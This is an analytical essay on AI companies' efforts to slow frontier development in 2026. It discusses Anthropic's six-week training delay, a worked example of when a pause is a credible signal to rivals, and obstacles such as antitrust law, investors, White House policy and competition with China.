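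Irving also denied that a company would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep such a promise, its managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. He has a point, although his own plan needs similar evidence later, when the company decides whether the others have followed. The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear, because nobody ever stops under a conditional promise, while under a limited pause one company has stopped for a while and its rivals have something definite to respond to.

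Anthropic's delay resembled this in that the company chose its own terms and gave its staff other work. But the delay covered the pretraining of one model, and Amodei tied its length to Anthropic's own security and alignment, so how long it lasted did not depend on whether rivals joined.

Amodei has a different theory of how going first helps. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. Something like this may have happened in September, when Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. But embedded evaluators do little to slow a company down. Amodei admits that an example has more influence when it comes from the leader, and a company that slowed down enough to matter might soon lose its lead.

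### When a pause is convincing

A rival can learn more from a pause than from a promise because a developer gives something up by pausing, but only if a developer that secretly meant to race would be unwilling to give up as much. In the first worked example, suppose a racing rival would hold back if the developer gave up enough by pausing. The most the developer would give up to persuade the rival depends on the harm it expects from racing.

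| Harm the developer expects | What it would do if its rival held back | Most it would pay to make its rival hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 3.2 |
| 3 | Race | 3.6 |
| 5 | Hold back | 5 |
| 10 | Hold back | 10 |

A rival can't tell whether a developer is sincere from a pause that loses it only 1, since every developer in the table would accept that loss to get its rival out of the way. Developers that would race wouldn't accept a loss of 4, but the others would, so a rival that sees a pause with that loss can conclude that the developer means it. Winning the race is worth 10 here, so a convincing pause has to lose the developer about two-fifths of the value of winning.

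Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But how much Anthropic gave up depends on what it would otherwise have done. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages, as in a normal cycle. If so, it gave up very little. A company with a run ready to start and thousands of chips waiting would have given up much more, but outsiders can't tell the two situations apart.

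Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is a reasonable argument at a company whose staff have been so willing to speak out, and it means a false announcement is risky even when the developer loses nothing by the delay. The argument is less reassuring about the future. A third commenter observed that a developer would be foolish to throw away its reputation for small gains while superintelligence was still some way off, so even one that planned to cheat in the last few months would behave well until then.

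OpenAI's decision to stay private raises the same difficulty. Altman gave up the money and prestige of going public in 2026 so that OpenAI could focus on safety. But according to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it was not short of money.

Rivals also have to hear about a delay in time to join it. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. That was probably a large sacrifice for a young company, but rivals who learned of the delay only afterwards couldn't join it.

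Inspection avoids much of this problem. If an evaluator could confirm that a training run was ready in November and that its chips did not go to another frontier model, that would establish that Anthropic was holding back for those six weeks, and the company would not have to sacrifice two-fifths of anything to be believed.

### Why so little slowed

Several things besides missing verification stood in the way, and better evidence would help with only some of them.

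| Obstacle | Could checkable evidence remove it? |
|---|---|
| Doubt about what rivals are doing | Largely, if it arrives soon enough |
| Competition law | No, but it would make a formal agreement less necessary |
| Investors | It could ease their fear of falling behind, but not their wish for profit |
| White House opposition | No |
| China | Only if it covers Chinese developers |
| Distrust of the proposers' motives | It could show what they do, whatever their motives |

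Verification cannot have been the only obstacle, because in 2026 the companies had not agreed on a pace, a ceiling or a date for a joint slowdown, so there was nothing to verify. They may have proposed nothing definite because they knew nobody could enforce it, and Amodei did put evaluators first in his plan. But companies waiting only for proof could have announced exactly what they would do once they had it, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals were still fairly general at the end of November.

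Competition law gave them one reason to stay vague. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they supply, and a pact to develop AI more slowly might look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes several ways developers could stop when a model showed dangerous capabilities. They might stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree to stop together, let a single auditor test all their models, or obey a legal requirement. Of these, an agreement among the companies raises the most serious problem under competition law, and a government order raises a much smaller one.

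Antitrust law did not prevent a company from slowing down by itself. Altman said publicly in September that OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Public evidence could help indirectly. If an outside body reported how fast each company was moving, each could respond without negotiating with the others, but companies that shared confidential plans for this purpose might attract the authorities' attention.

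Investors are harder to persuade. Basu describes an Anthropic prospectus that gave a prospective valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a flotation. It announced its training delay eleven days later, after it had received the money. Shareholders would worry less about losing customers to rivals if they could see that those rivals were also holding back, but they would still want the profits that a faster company could earn.

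The White House wanted the companies to move fast and regulate themselves, which helps explain why no binding rule appeared. That preference explains much less about what the companies did voluntarily. Sacks even dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. An administration that thinks a slowdown would help China would want evidence about China, and proof that Google was acting responsibly would not address that concern.

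Competition with China limits how long American companies can wait. Amodei wrote in September that if they slowed down by more than their lead, unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead, so fear of China is a poor reason to refuse a two-month pause, though it is a good reason to refuse a two-year one. Longer pauses would need China's agreement and some way of checking it. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Alexander, makes fun of how often people overlook this. A supporter keeps proposing that both countries pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused alone.

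Finally, many people didn't believe the companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but observes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and could revise the proposals whenever they became inconvenient. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He doubts that evaluators would help, since they would either earn much less than the engineers beside them and end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, or depend on Anthropic's investors for their pay. He wants the government to impose the rules.

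His suspicion is healthy, but a rival doesn't need to settle whether Amodei is an idealist or a salesman, because a company that slows down for selfish reasons has still slowed down. The rival needs to know whether the promised restraint is happening and whether it will last. Anthropic has given its critics a small test of this. By January, its evaluators should be able to say whether the company really delayed the training run, what it did with the idle chips, and whether the hundred or so employees are still working on alignment.
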